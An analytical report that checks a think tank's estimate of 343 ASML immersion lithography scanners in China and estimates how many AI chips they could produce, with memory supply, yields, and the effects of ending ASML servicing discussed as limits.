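The CTS count is the most detailed public estimate of how many imported immersion scanners Chinese chipmakers have. CTS published it in the report *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of the US AI Advantage*. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026), an article from a Hungarian technology site, dates the report to September 2026. On 3 October, 台灣大紀元's *報告：中共囤積ASML曝光機 美應全面禁售* (2026), from the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times, covered what is evidently the same report and attributed it to a former US export control official.

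CTS wants the US and its allies to stop all sales of immersion scanners to China, according to WinFuture. A high count supports that position by showing how many scanners China could buy under the existing rules. But it also makes a ban on new sales look less useful, since China would keep the machines it already has. CTS therefore had no simple reason to exaggerate the count.

ASML doesn't publish its deliveries to China by model, so CTS estimated them, and WinFuture notes that ASML's accounts can't confirm the result. But ASML does publish its worldwide sales, and *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, gives China's share of those sales up to 2024. Together these figures show whether the count is plausible.

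### What the 343 includes

WinFuture gives CTS's numbers for three ASML models. Subtracting them from the total leaves 45 other scanners.

| Scanner | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 270 | 79% |
| NXT:2050i | 22 | 6% |
| NXT:2000i | 6 | 2% |
| Other models | 45 | 13% |
| **Total** | **343** | **100%** |

WinFuture also says that the three named models come to 296, but their counts add up to 298. The discrepancy could come from rounding, if the exact count of NXT:1980i scanners was 268 and someone rounded it to 270, or from an addition error. A difference of two machines is too small to affect anything else.

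The 45 other scanners are probably mostly older ASML models, such as the NXT:1950i and NXT:1965Ci, and perhaps some from Nikon. They may also include a few of the best machines in China, because the House committee found that Chinese firms had bought the NXT:2100i, which is newer than any model in WinFuture's breakdown. Unless CTS grouped those machines with the NXT:2050i or missed them, they are among the 45, and China has slightly more than 298 scanners that meet the overlay requirement for 7nm.

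Press accounts differ on the period covered. WinFuture says the 343 machines arrived from 2012 onwards, while HardverFokusz.hu refers only to recent years. The starting year can't affect the number of NXT:1980i scanners, because ASML shipped the first one in 2015, but it could affect the number of older machines. ASML was already selling immersion scanners for volume production in 2006, and a count that starts in 2012 leaves out any that Chinese fabs bought before then.

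It is less clear whether all 343 belong to Chinese companies. WinFuture describes them as machines that Chinese chipmakers have, but also as machines delivered to China, which would include those at fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run there. ASML reports its regional sales by shipment location, as TrendForce notes, so a scanner for Samsung's plant in Xi'an counts as a sale to China. If CTS used regional figures without subtracting the foreign companies' machines, Chinese companies have fewer than 343.

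Second-hand trade could push the number the other way, because a used scanner that a Chinese fab bought from a dealer in another country wouldn't appear in ASML's sales to China.

### The purchases of 2024 and 2025

CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, and paid more than €11.6 billion for them. The average price would be:

€11.6 billion / 179 = €65 million

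That is a normal price. SemiWiki put a high-end DUV scanner at about €60 million in 2023. AEI estimates that Chinese firms bought roughly 90 immersion scanners in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion in total. That is $56 million to $78 million each, or about €51 million to €72 million at that year's exchange rates.

The number for 2024 also agrees with the sales data. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, and the House committee found that 70% of them went to China:

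0.70 × 129 = 90

The match is so close that CTS may have done the same multiplication. AEI based its estimate of about 90 on the 70% share, so the two think tanks' figures may have the same origin, in which case they don't confirm each other. The share itself is good evidence because the committee took it from ASML's records.

But the 70% covers every type of immersion scanner, and CTS counts all 90 as NXT:1980i machines. This is probably close to the truth, because Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i had fallen to zero by then. A few of the 90 could still be older models such as the NXT:1965Ci, which needed no Dutch licence.

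The 2025 figure is harder to check because the committee's data end in the first months of that year. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, as Killian also reports, so 89 would be 68% of them. ASML's total system sales to China give an indirect test, because the scanners can't have cost more than that total. The table divides the €11.6 billion between the two years in proportion to the number of scanners.

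| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's immersion scanner sales worldwide | 129 | 131 |
| NXT:1980i sales to China, CTS estimate | 90 | 89 |
| China's share | 70% | 68% |
| ASML's system sales to China | €8.9 billion | €8.1 billion |
| Cost of the NXT:1980i scanners | €5.8 billion | €5.8 billion |
| Left for all other equipment | €3.1 billion | €2.3 billion |

The NXT:1980i would account for 66% of ASML's system sales to China in 2024 and 71% in 2025. The rest has to cover dry scanners and measuring equipment. In 2024, 64% of ASML's dry scanners went to China. If that share applies to all 245 non-immersion DUV machines, China bought about 157 of them, and the remaining €3.1 billion is about €20 million each. That figure is reasonable because dry scanners are much cheaper than immersion scanners.

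A 2025 figure much lower than 89 would be hard to reconcile with ASML's sales. If China had taken only half of ASML's immersion scanners that year, about 66 machines, they would have cost €4.3 billion, leaving €3.8 billion for other equipment. That is more than China spent on other equipment in 2024, although ASML's worldwide sales of other DUV scanners fell by 40%. The figure could still be somewhat below 89, because the calculation depends on the average price.

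Press accounts mislabel the percentages they use to support these estimates. WinFuture describes China's 41% for 2024 and 33% for 2025 as shares of the systems delivered, and HardverFokusz.hu describes them as shares of revenue. They are shares of ASML's revenue from new systems only. China's share by number of machines was higher in 2024, at 59%, because most of the scanners it bought were far cheaper than the EUV machines ASML sold elsewhere.

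If CTS is right about 2025, the Dutch licence requirement barely reduced Chinese purchases of the NXT:1980i. Every NXT:1980i that ASML shipped to China in 2025 needed a licence, so the Dutch government would have either received far more than the five applications a year it had expected or granted licences that each covered many scanners.

### Purchases before 2024

Subtracting the purchases of 2024 and 2025 from the total leaves the scanners that China already had:

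343 − 179 = 164

ASML had delivered more than 1,100 immersion scanners worldwide by August 2023. China's 164 would be about 15% of that total, or slightly less if deliveries from late 2023 are included. The House committee's shares are higher, 26% for 2022 and 45% for 2023, but they cover only the last two years of a much longer period. China had few fabs that needed immersion scanners in the 2000s and early 2010s, so its average share over the whole period should be lower.

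The same subtraction gives 91 NXT:1980i scanners bought before 2024. The committee reports that Chinese orders for the model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. If deliveries followed orders, China received slightly more than 30 in 2023. That leaves about 60 for the eight years from 2015 to 2022, or seven to eight a year.

None of these results is implausible, though they don't prove that the total is right. An error of a hundred machines would probably have produced a contradiction. If the total were 243, for example, China would have had only 64 scanners before 2024. Its 45% share of ASML's immersion sales in 2023 would account for most of those 64, leaving very few for SMIC, the memory makers and everyone else in all earlier years.

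By CTS's figures, 52% of China's immersion scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025. China would also have about a quarter of the roughly 1,400 immersion scanners that ASML had delivered worldwide by the start of 2026.

### Other estimates of the total

Most of the other published numbers cover different sets of machines.

| Source | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CTS, September 2026 | 343 | Immersion scanners at the start of 2026 |
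| AEI, 2026 | Several hundred | DUV lithography machines |
| @lithos_graphein, November 2026 | 350 | Advanced lithography tools in operation |
| Tom's Hardware, 2023 | About 1,400 | ASML's DUV scanners and measuring machines |

The largest figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). It includes dry scanners and the separate machines that measure wafers. If China had about 164 immersion scanners at the end of 2023, they made up about 12% of that total.

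An ASML representative told Tom's Hardware that the 600 in that headline came from a mistranslation, and that 600 was ASML's target for how many DUV machines it could build each year, for the whole world, by 2025 or 2026. Adding it to the 1,400 therefore gives a total for China's fleet that ASML never forecast.

The figure closest to CTS's is from @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, an essay on export controls by a writer who uses a social media handle as a pen name. It puts the number in operation at an estimated 350. This looks like independent support for the CTS count, but the dates don't fit. CTS counted machines at the start of 2026, and the essay appeared on 23 November. If Chinese firms had gone on buying at the pace of 2025, they would have added about 80 scanners by then:

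343 + 80 = 423

Sales have probably been slower than that. According to TrendForce, China's share of ASML's system sales was 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, down from 33% in 2025. But an increase of seven machines in almost eleven months would mean sales had nearly stopped. The 350 is more likely the CTS figure rounded up, with "delivered" changed to "in operation".

AEI published its estimate before CTS did, and "several hundred" could mean anything from about 200 up. So there is still only one detailed count, and it is almost a year out of date.

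### Delivered, installed and stored

The headline of Shilov's article says that China "stockpiled" the 343 tools, and WinFuture's uses a German word for hoarding. Both words suggest machines in storage. By WinFuture's account, though, the number is a total of deliveries over 14 years. A scanner that ASML delivered in that time may be:

- **in use**, printing wafers in a fab;
- **on its way into use**, because the fab is still being built or engineers are still setting the machine up;
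- **in reserve**, because the owner bought it for a later expansion or as a source of spare parts;
- **out of service**, because the owner has retired it or taken it apart.

WinFuture says it is unclear how many of the NXT:1980i, NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i scanners are still running. ASML presumably knows roughly how many, since its engineers set up and service most of them.

Many of the machines must be in use. SMIC makes its 7nm chips on its installed ASML scanners, according to Tom's Hardware, and The Next Web notes that fabs testing Chinese scanners still use ASML's for production. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* summarises a Financial Times report that fabs have fitted older NXT scanners with better wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems. The fabs reportedly got the parts through secondary channels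 and hired independent engineers to do the work.

A fab with plenty of unused NXT:1980i scanners would have less reason to do this. It might still want the upgrades for better overlay, because new machines with tighter overlay than the NXT:1980i are even harder for Chinese firms to buy. If the upgrades work, some of the 45 other scanners may now also be good enough for 7nm chips, so a count by original model will understate what the machines can do.

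A few scanners may no longer exist as complete machines. The Financial Times's sources said Yuliangsheng might have bought its Zeiss lenses second-hand. If it did, the lenses probably came from dismantled ASML scanners.

There was little direct evidence for the early claims of a stockpile. In 2023 a writer on SemiWiki argued that China had accumulated more foreign chipmaking equipment than it needed for current or even near-future production, and invited readers to imagine a warehouse full of crates. The writer cited China's share of third-quarter sales, which was 46% at ASML and 48% at Lam Research. Those percentages show that China bought a lot of equipment, but not where it went. The House committee worded its suspicion of stockpiling more carefully, but it also relied on sales data.

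Some scanners stand idle even when nobody is stockpiling them. If it takes six months to get a newly delivered scanner into production, a country that receives 89 a year would have about 45 waiting at any time. The wait is longer if the machine arrives before the building is ready.

The delivery dates give a rough upper limit on the number in storage. If Chinese fabs had installed everything that arrived before 2025 and nothing that arrived afterwards, 89 scanners would have been in storage at the start of 2026, or 26% of the total. For half the total to be in storage, the fabs would also have had to leave nearly every NXT:1980i delivered in 2024 uninstalled. That would have been expensive while SMIC was expanding its 7nm production and the memory makers were adding capacity. The fabs could therefore plausibly have a substantial reserve, but not one of all 343 tools.

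### The reports of a three-year buffer

The best evidence of deliberate storage appeared in September 2026, a few weeks before the press covered the CTS report. Several outlets reported that Chinese companies had about three years' worth of ASML scanners. *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), attributes the claim to the Financial Times. The Next Web attributes it to a Financial Times article by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu about Huawei's support for Chinese toolmakers. The reports therefore count as one piece of evidence.

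The original claim is narrower than the phrase "three-year buffer" suggests. According to 自由時報, two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, bought enough DUV scanners from ASML to secure their expansion for the next three years. This means they could keep adding production lines until about 2029 without another delivery. The headline describes this as three years' worth of use, which is different because a fab that stops buying scanners can still make as many chips as before, for as long as it can maintain the machines.

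The claim in these accounts doesn't cover SMIC or Huawei's fabs, which make AI processors. The accounts also refer to DUV scanners in general, so the purchases may include dry machines, which CTS didn't count. And CXMT and YMTC may have received some of the scanners in 2026, after the date of the CTS count. It would be wrong to add the buffer to the 343 or to assume that the 343 already includes all of it.

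The fall in ASML's sales to China in 2026 fits the report, since companies that have bought three years ahead don't need to buy much more. But it isn't strong confirmation, because China's share would also have fallen if the Dutch government had granted fewer licences or customers elsewhere had spent more on EUV.

Part of the buffer may be ordinary preparation for new factories. KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* reports that YMTC is building a third plant in Wuhan and aims to start production in 2027. That plant needs its scanners well before production starts, regardless of export rules. But companies rarely buy such expensive machines three years before they need them, because doing so ties up money and newer models come out. CXMT and YMTC had a good reason to do it anyway, because by September 2026 the US was considering tighter limits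 on both the sale and the servicing of DUV scanners in China.

### Which fabs have the scanners

The House committee's customer lists and press reports on individual companies give only a partial picture of who owns the 343 machines.

| Company | Main products | Evidence about its scanners |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Logic chips, including 7nm | Makes 7nm chips on ASML immersion scanners |
| CXMT | DRAM memory | Reportedly has enough DUV scanners for three years of expansion |
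| YMTC | NAND memory, with DRAM planned | Reportedly has enough DUV scanners for three years of expansion |
| SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn | Various, linked to Huawei | Among ASML's largest Chinese customers, scanner types unknown |
| Pengxinwei | Advanced logic chips, linked to Huawei | Among ASML's largest Chinese customers, scanner types unknown |

SMIC is the only company in the table with well-documented 7nm production. Nikkei reports that SMIC is expanding plants in Beijing to make 7nm and 14nm chips, in addition to the 7nm lines at SMIC South. SMIC also makes older-generation chips, so it can't use all its immersion scanners for 7nm.

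Many Chinese chipmakers probably own some of the tools, because most could buy an NXT:1980i without a licence until September 2024. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, warned that China could still get older immersion scanners by exploiting gaps in the controls, according to TrendForce's December 2025 summary of its report.

The scanners at CXMT and YMTC don't print AI processors, but they matter for AI because those processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed next to the processor. YMTC has so far made NAND, the memory used for storage. KrASIA's sources say the company now plans to use half of the new Wuhan plant for DRAM and to work with a Chinese memory assembler on HBM for AI computing. Three people told Nikkei Asia that YMTC had largely got around the export controls by finding ways to make memory with less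 advanced machines.

If most of the scanners bought in 2024 and 2025 went to memory makers, far fewer than 270 NXT:1980i scanners are available for 7nm logic. Some of the memory makers' scanners could be moved to logic later, since the same model can print both. But CXMT and YMTC would then lose capacity for memory, including the DRAM that China needs for its AI processors.

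## How many AI chips the scanners could make

Shilov's headline in October 2026 was that 270 ASML scanners in China "can produce 7nm processors". This describes what the machines can print, which is very different from what Chinese fabs now print with them. If all 270 worked only on 7nm-class chips, they would have enough exposure time for about a million wafers a month. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, probably needs between 2,000 and 9,000 newly made wafers a month for its 2026 AI processors. Scanner time therefore does not currently limit China's AI chip output; memory supply and yield matter far more.

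### The capacity calculation

A scanner's monthly output depends on its speed, how much of the time it is doing productive work, and how many times each wafer has to pass through it:

**wafers per month = wafers per hour × hours × productive share / immersion exposures per wafer**

Take a scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour, works productively for 70% of a 720-hour month, and exposes each wafer 35 times:

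275 × 720 × 0.70 / 35 = 3,960 wafers a month

For 270 scanners, that comes to 1.07 million wafers a month.

Published figures support these inputs, and the speed is the most certain. ASML rates the NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers an hour and the NXT:1980Fi at 330, and AEI thinks most of the immersion scanners China bought in 2024 are in the faster class. The 70% is what an NXT:2000i achieved on its record day. An average day must be worse, so a cautious calculation should use a lower share, such as 50%.

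The number of exposures per wafer is the least certain input. AEI counts about a dozen critical layers, which would need 24 to 48 exposures at two to four each. The true number for these layers may be towards the lower end because self-aligned patterning needs fewer exposures. Some less critical layers, including M4 to M6 in SMIC's N+3 process, also need a single exposure each on an immersion scanner. At the extreme, a fab could run 80 exposures per wafer on immersion scanners, roughly AEI's count of all the lithography steps in a 7nm chip, but it would have little reason to because dry scanners can print many of those layers at lower cost.

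| Case | Wafers per hour | Productive share | Immersion exposures | Wafers per month, one scanner | Wafers per month, 270 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 330 | 70% | 24 | 6,930 | 1.87 million |
| Middle | 275 | 70% | 36 | 3,850 | 1.04 million |
| Slow | 275 | 50% | 48 | 2,060 | 557,000 |
| Extreme | 275 | 50% | 80 | 1,240 | 334,000 |

AEI made a similar estimate for the roughly 90 immersion scanners that Chinese firms bought in 2024. It put the maximum for one machine at 2.4 million passes a year, which is 275 wafers an hour with no downtime, and concluded that the 90 machines could sustain several million 7nm-class wafer starts. In the middle case above, the same machines could process 4.2 million wafers a year. The two results agree partly because they share inputs, so the comparison does little more than check the arithmetic.

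All four cases leave out some of the ways a real fab loses scanner time. Engineers use some scanner time for test wafers, and the fab has to strip and re-expose wafers with bad patterns. Keeping each wafer on one scanner for better overlay also leaves other scanners idle.

### From wafers to AI chips

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing capacity, it contains two logic dies, or pieces of silicon, of about 400 mm² each. Its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, has two of about 665 mm² each. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 complete dies of the smaller size or 80 of the larger.

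Yield then determines how many of them work. The exponential yield formula converts any assumption about SMIC's phone chips into one for larger dies. Suppose that 80% of Huawei's 140 mm² phone chips work. A die of 400 mm² is 2.86 times as large, so its yield would be:

0.80^2.86 = 53%

If only half of the phone chips work, the yield for the 400 mm² die is 14%. The yields in these two scenarios fall on either side of the 20% that AEI cites for SMIC's 5nm process.

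| | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 80 |
| Chips per wafer if 80% of phone chips work | 38 | 14 |
| Chips per wafer if 50% of phone chips work | 10 | 1 or 2 |

The calculation leaves out packaging losses and dies that Huawei can still use by switching off faulty circuits, but it shows why Huawei made the dies smaller. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whose yields are better, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change, and says that SMIC makes the 950's dies on N+3. TechInsights had doubted that N+3 was viable for data-centre chips because of its yields on large dies, a problem that Huawei's smaller dies partly avoid.

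Epoch AI compares chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so a wafer yields 19 H100-equivalents in the better scenario and five in the worse one.

Multiplying this by the wafer figures gives the ceiling for 270 scanners that make nothing except Ascend 950 dies. In the middle case with the better yield, the result is:

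1.04 million × 12 × 19 = 237 million H100-equivalents a year

Even with the worse yield, the extreme case gives 20 million chips a year, close to the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

### What Huawei is producing in 2026

Huawei's actual output is far below either ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The second figure matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectation. Epoch AI reached it by adding up the memory available for each type of chip:

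| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 1.5 million chips have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share would reach only 6%.

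These comparisons use paper figures, and Epoch AI expects real performance to be lower, mainly because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. If each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, each 910C must count as about 0.8 to make up the total. Tom's Hardware reports that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek tested it on inference (running a finished model). If every Ascend chip fell short of its paper figure by the same proportion, Huawei's 2026 output would be worth about 660,000 H100s in use.

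CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, goes further, arguing that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. A hundred times 880,000 is 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia is making in 2026, so Nvidia would have to expand almost eightfold in a year for the claim to hold. CFR presumably started from a much lower figure for Huawei. Its comparison with imports is more useful. CFR calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips, if the US allowed their export in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, so the shipment would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

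The shortage also affects companies that use the chips, such as DeepSeek. When it released its V4 model in April 2026, DeepSeek warned that it would have trouble serving enough users until the second half of the year, when it expected more Ascend 950s, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek also expected to cut the price of V4-Pro once Huawei had increased production. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR was already in mass production in the first quarter, but Huawei had scheduled the 950DT, the version with faster memory, for the fourth quarter.

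Serving a model is easier for Chinese chips than training one. The South China Morning Post reported in April that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. A team led by Huawei has since used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek models, or refine them after the main training run. This is an advance, but the cluster was equivalent on paper to only about 800 H100s.

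Some of Huawei's chips go into its own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in March, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The current capacity equals about 9% of the computing power of all the Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026. But the site's growth is weak evidence of SMIC's progress, because Epoch AI thinks the site runs on 910B and 910C chips, and Huawei made many of its 910Cs with TSMC dies.

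### How many scanners that output needs

SMIC and the fabs linked to Huawei don't publish their 7nm wafer capacity, but Huawei's output gives a rough idea of how much of it AI chips use. Epoch AI's estimate of that output includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. With the better yield, SMIC could make them from about 28,000 wafers, or 2,400 a month. With the worse yield, it would need about 9,000 a month.

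In the middle case, one scanner can handle 3,850 wafers a month, so less than one scanner would be enough at the better yield. Even in the extreme case with the worse yield, seven or eight would be. A real production line would spread the work over more machines, but the total exposure time would be the same.

Phone chips take up more capacity. If SMIC also made 50 million Kirin processors in 2026, and half of the chips on each wafer worked, those processors would need another 18,500 wafers a month. The total would then be about 27,500, which is 3% of the middle-case ceiling and 8% of the extreme one. Orders from other Chinese chip designers would raise the total, but they would have to be many times larger than Huawei's to occupy all 270 scanners.

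AEI argued in April that China's scanners would "almost certainly" be able to print Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. This is very likely true, since a handful of scanners could do it. But because so few are needed, the claim doesn't show that buying more scanners would have increased Huawei's output.

### Why most of the scanners make other chips

Most of the scanners print memory and older types of logic chip. CTS recognises this in its proposals. According to WinFuture, CTS wants to stop Chinese firms from later making advanced chips on machines they bought for less demanding processes.

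A fab that switched from older chips to 7nm would lose much of its existing output. If a 28nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures, a scanner that can support 3,850 wafers a month at 7nm could instead support almost 13,900 at 28nm. The fab would therefore give up more than three 28nm wafers for every 7nm wafer it gained.

To make 7nm chips, the fab would also need more of nearly every other kind of machine. A 28nm line has enough etching and deposition machines for a 28nm process. Self-aligned quadruple patterning adds two coatings and at least four etches to a single layer, and cutting the lines adds more steps. The fab would also need inspection machines that can find much smaller defects. US controls cover many of the tools that only advanced production requires, so a fab with plenty of NXT:1980i scanners may be unable to get the other machines it needs for 7nm chips unless Chinese toolmakers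 can supply them.

Experienced engineers may be harder to find than machines. SMIC has worked on its 7nm generations for years, yet American Affairs describes its yields on Huawei's most advanced designs as often low and inconsistent, because SMIC is pushing its ASML scanners beyond their intended use. A fab new to multipatterning would start with worse yields. SMIC's licensing of N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong should help Hua Hong learn faster, but it would still need to adjust the recipes for its own machines.

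Yield can change output more than scanner purchases can. The number of Ascend 950s per wafer rises from 10 in the worse scenario to 38 in the better one. At a constant yield, SMIC would have to process almost four times as many wafers to get the same increase.

### The memory limit

An AI processor repeatedly reads a model's parameters from memory while it generates an answer, and ordinary memory is too slow to keep up. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast enough because thousands of tiny wires connect it to the processor. Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. The Chinese suppliers CXMT and Wuhan-based XMC can provide enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each. Equipping all 1.5 million Ascend chips with 96 GB each would take about six times as much HBM.

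Huawei has designed its products around the HBM shortage. A chip runs a model in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's parameters for each piece. The 950PR is designed for the first stage. Its memory, probably a cheaper type of DRAM, has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT has the same processor dies, but its HBM delivers 4 terabytes a second, so it suits the second stage. This lets Huawei sell twice as many chips as its HBM supply would allow, although half of them are less useful for generating text.

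HBM also needs immersion scanners, because the finest patterns in modern DRAM require multipatterning. The amount of scanner time is modest, however. Assume that each DRAM die holds 2 GB and that a wafer yields 400 working dies. A chip with 96 GB needs 48 of them, or 0.12 of a wafer. To equip 1.5 million chips a year, the memory makers would have to process:

1.5 million × 0.12 / 12 = 15,000 wafers a month

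Even if a DRAM wafer needed as many exposures as a 7nm wafer, four scanners could handle the DRAM wafers in the middle case, and 13 could in the extreme case. CXMT reportedly already has enough DUV scanners for three years of expansion. A lack of scanners is therefore unlikely to be the reason for the HBM shortage in 2026.

Stacking is a more likely cause. The manufacturer has to make vertical connections through each die, thin it, and bond it precisely to the next. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of success, only about 66% of stacks will work (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). A memory maker that is good at ordinary DRAM can therefore still lose much of its output at this stage.

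The memory limit should ease, but not quickly enough to bring Huawei level with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable HBM to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost threefold to ninefold. The two gaps multiply:

11 × 9 = 99

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would therefore be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced, it would have eleven times the memory, but its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

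### The CTS projection

CTS's projection covers a much longer period, the next five to ten years, with and without further scanner imports, and reaches hundreds of millions of H100-equivalents. Considering only scanner time, a total of that size is possible. For example, 200 million over ten years is 20 million a year. With the better yield, that requires about 88,000 wafers a month, which 23 scanners could process in the middle case. With the worse yield and in the extreme case, the same output would take all 270 scanners.

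The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table starts from the middle case with the better yield and changes one input at a time.

| Change | H100-equivalents per year |
|---|---|
| None | 237 million |
| 50% productive time instead of 70% | 169 million |
| 80 exposures per wafer instead of 36 | 107 million |
| The worse yield | 62 million |
| 10% of the scanners make AI chips | 24 million |
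| All four changes | 2 million |

Over ten years, the 270 scanners could make anywhere from 20 million to more than two billion H100-equivalents. Of the factors in the table, the share of scanners that make AI chips affects the total most. That share depends on decisions by Chinese chipmakers and their government as well as on engineering.

Better chip designs will help less than Huawei's plans suggest. Huawei expects the Ascend 970 of 2028 to have four times the performance of the 950, but SMIC's next process will probably raise transistor density by only about 20%. Epoch AI concludes that most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Chips with more silicon use more of each wafer, so computing power rises far less per wafer than per chip. Huawei plans to stack logic dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, but each layer will still use wafer area.

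Further imports would greatly raise the ceiling on AI chip production. If China kept buying 89 scanners a year, as CTS estimates it did in 2025, and brought them into use evenly through each year, it would have 82% more scanner time over five years than with the 270 alone, and 2.6 times as much over ten. Chinese-built scanners are unlikely to make up for a lack of imports soon, since the base rates that Low and colleagues calculated suggest they will reach large-scale 7nm use around 2035.

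More scanners raise AI chip output only once scanner time limits production. As long as a small fraction of the existing machines can handle all of Huawei's orders, China gains more from additional HBM or better yields. Extra imports would still let it expand AI chip production later without taking scanners away from making older chips and memory.

Actual production would have to grow extremely fast to reach CTS's range. If Huawei's output doubled every year from 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, its total from 2027 on would pass 200 million in 2033. Huawei would make about 113 million that year, nearly five times Nvidia's 2026 output. Production at that rate would occupy about 128 scanners in the middle case with the better yield, so scanner time could become a constraint in the early 2030s. Huawei almost doubled its number of chips between 2025 and 2026, but with help from stockpiled dies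 and foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out by the end of the year. The projection also requires scanners that are already several years old to keep working for up to another decade.

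## What happens to the scanners if ASML stops servicing them

If ASML stopped servicing its immersion scanners in China, they would probably run for months and many could last for years, but nobody has published measurements of how fast they would deteriorate. SMIC makes its 7nm chips on these machines, and the CTS projection of future AI chip output requires them to work for up to another decade. Some American analysts want to end servicing to reduce that output. ASML and at least one veteran lithography engineer think ending it would help China build its own scanners.

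### Which parts wear out

| Part | How it deteriorates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Laser chamber | Electrodes erode and the gas becomes contaminated | Unstable light, and eventually none |
| Lenses and mirrors | Intense 193 nm light slowly alters the glass and coatings | Blurred or distorted patterns |
| Immersion hood | Residue builds up and seals wear | Bubbles and stray droplets that ruin chips |
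| Wafer stage | Moving cables and hoses fatigue, and the pins that hold the wafer wear down | Overlay and focus errors |

The laser would probably cause the first serious shortage. It makes 193 nm light by sending electric discharges through a gas mixture up to 6,000 times a second, and the discharges gradually destroy the electrodes. If a scanner works 6,000 hours a year and fires the laser for a third of that time, the number of pulses is:

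6,000 × 3,600 × 6,000 / 3 = 43 billion a year

Laser chambers last for tens of billions of pulses, so a busy scanner would need a new one roughly every year or two, assuming a typical figure for how much the laser fires. If ASML withdrew, scanners with lasers from Japan's Gigaphoton rather than ASML's Cymer could still get new chambers, unless Japan imposed the same restriction.

The projection lens lasts much longer, but only Zeiss makes it. Without ASML's help, a fab would have to adjust a deteriorating lens to correct it or replace it with one from another scanner.

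AEI says that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site in China. In the 2024 article *Lithography*, a lithography engineer using the pseudonym Lithos Graphien wrote that the machines are very reliable and can often run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part. But he expected that without parts, each one would eventually become an "idle boat anchor".

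Fabs also depend on ASML's staff. Kevin Wang, an application engineer for ASML in China, says that customers have to learn to use the scanners, and that engineers like him guide them and solve problems. Some of this expertise is already in China. ASML has advertised a job in Shanghai, *助理客户服务工程师-光刻机 Associate Engineer-Scanner*, that is open to applicants with no experience and includes on-the-job training with a mentor. If ASML withdrew, Chinese fabs could try to hire the people it had trained.

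### Software and machine data

Even a scanner with no broken parts needs frequent calibration. Engineers print test patterns, measure where they land and load corrections into the machine. Fabs can do much of this themselves, but ASML writes the control software and diagnostic tools.

@lithos_graphein, apparently the same engineer under a newer pen name, says the scanners also generate data that the fabs can't see. ASML uses this data to improve its machines. ASML's recruitment material confirms that diagnostics are central to its plans. An advertisement for a data engineer in Shanghai describes a goal of "predictive and self-healing" service by about 2030 but doesn't specify which data ASML keeps from its customers.

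ASML could also use the control software to degrade a scanner without disabling it. In 2024 Graphien suggested that ASML could send restricted scanners in China an update that raised their overlay error to 2.5 nm but left their speed unchanged. ASML could reverse the change if the rules were relaxed or the owner sold the machine abroad. A reader objected that Chinese engineers could restore the old settings, so the update would only be a temporary obstacle.

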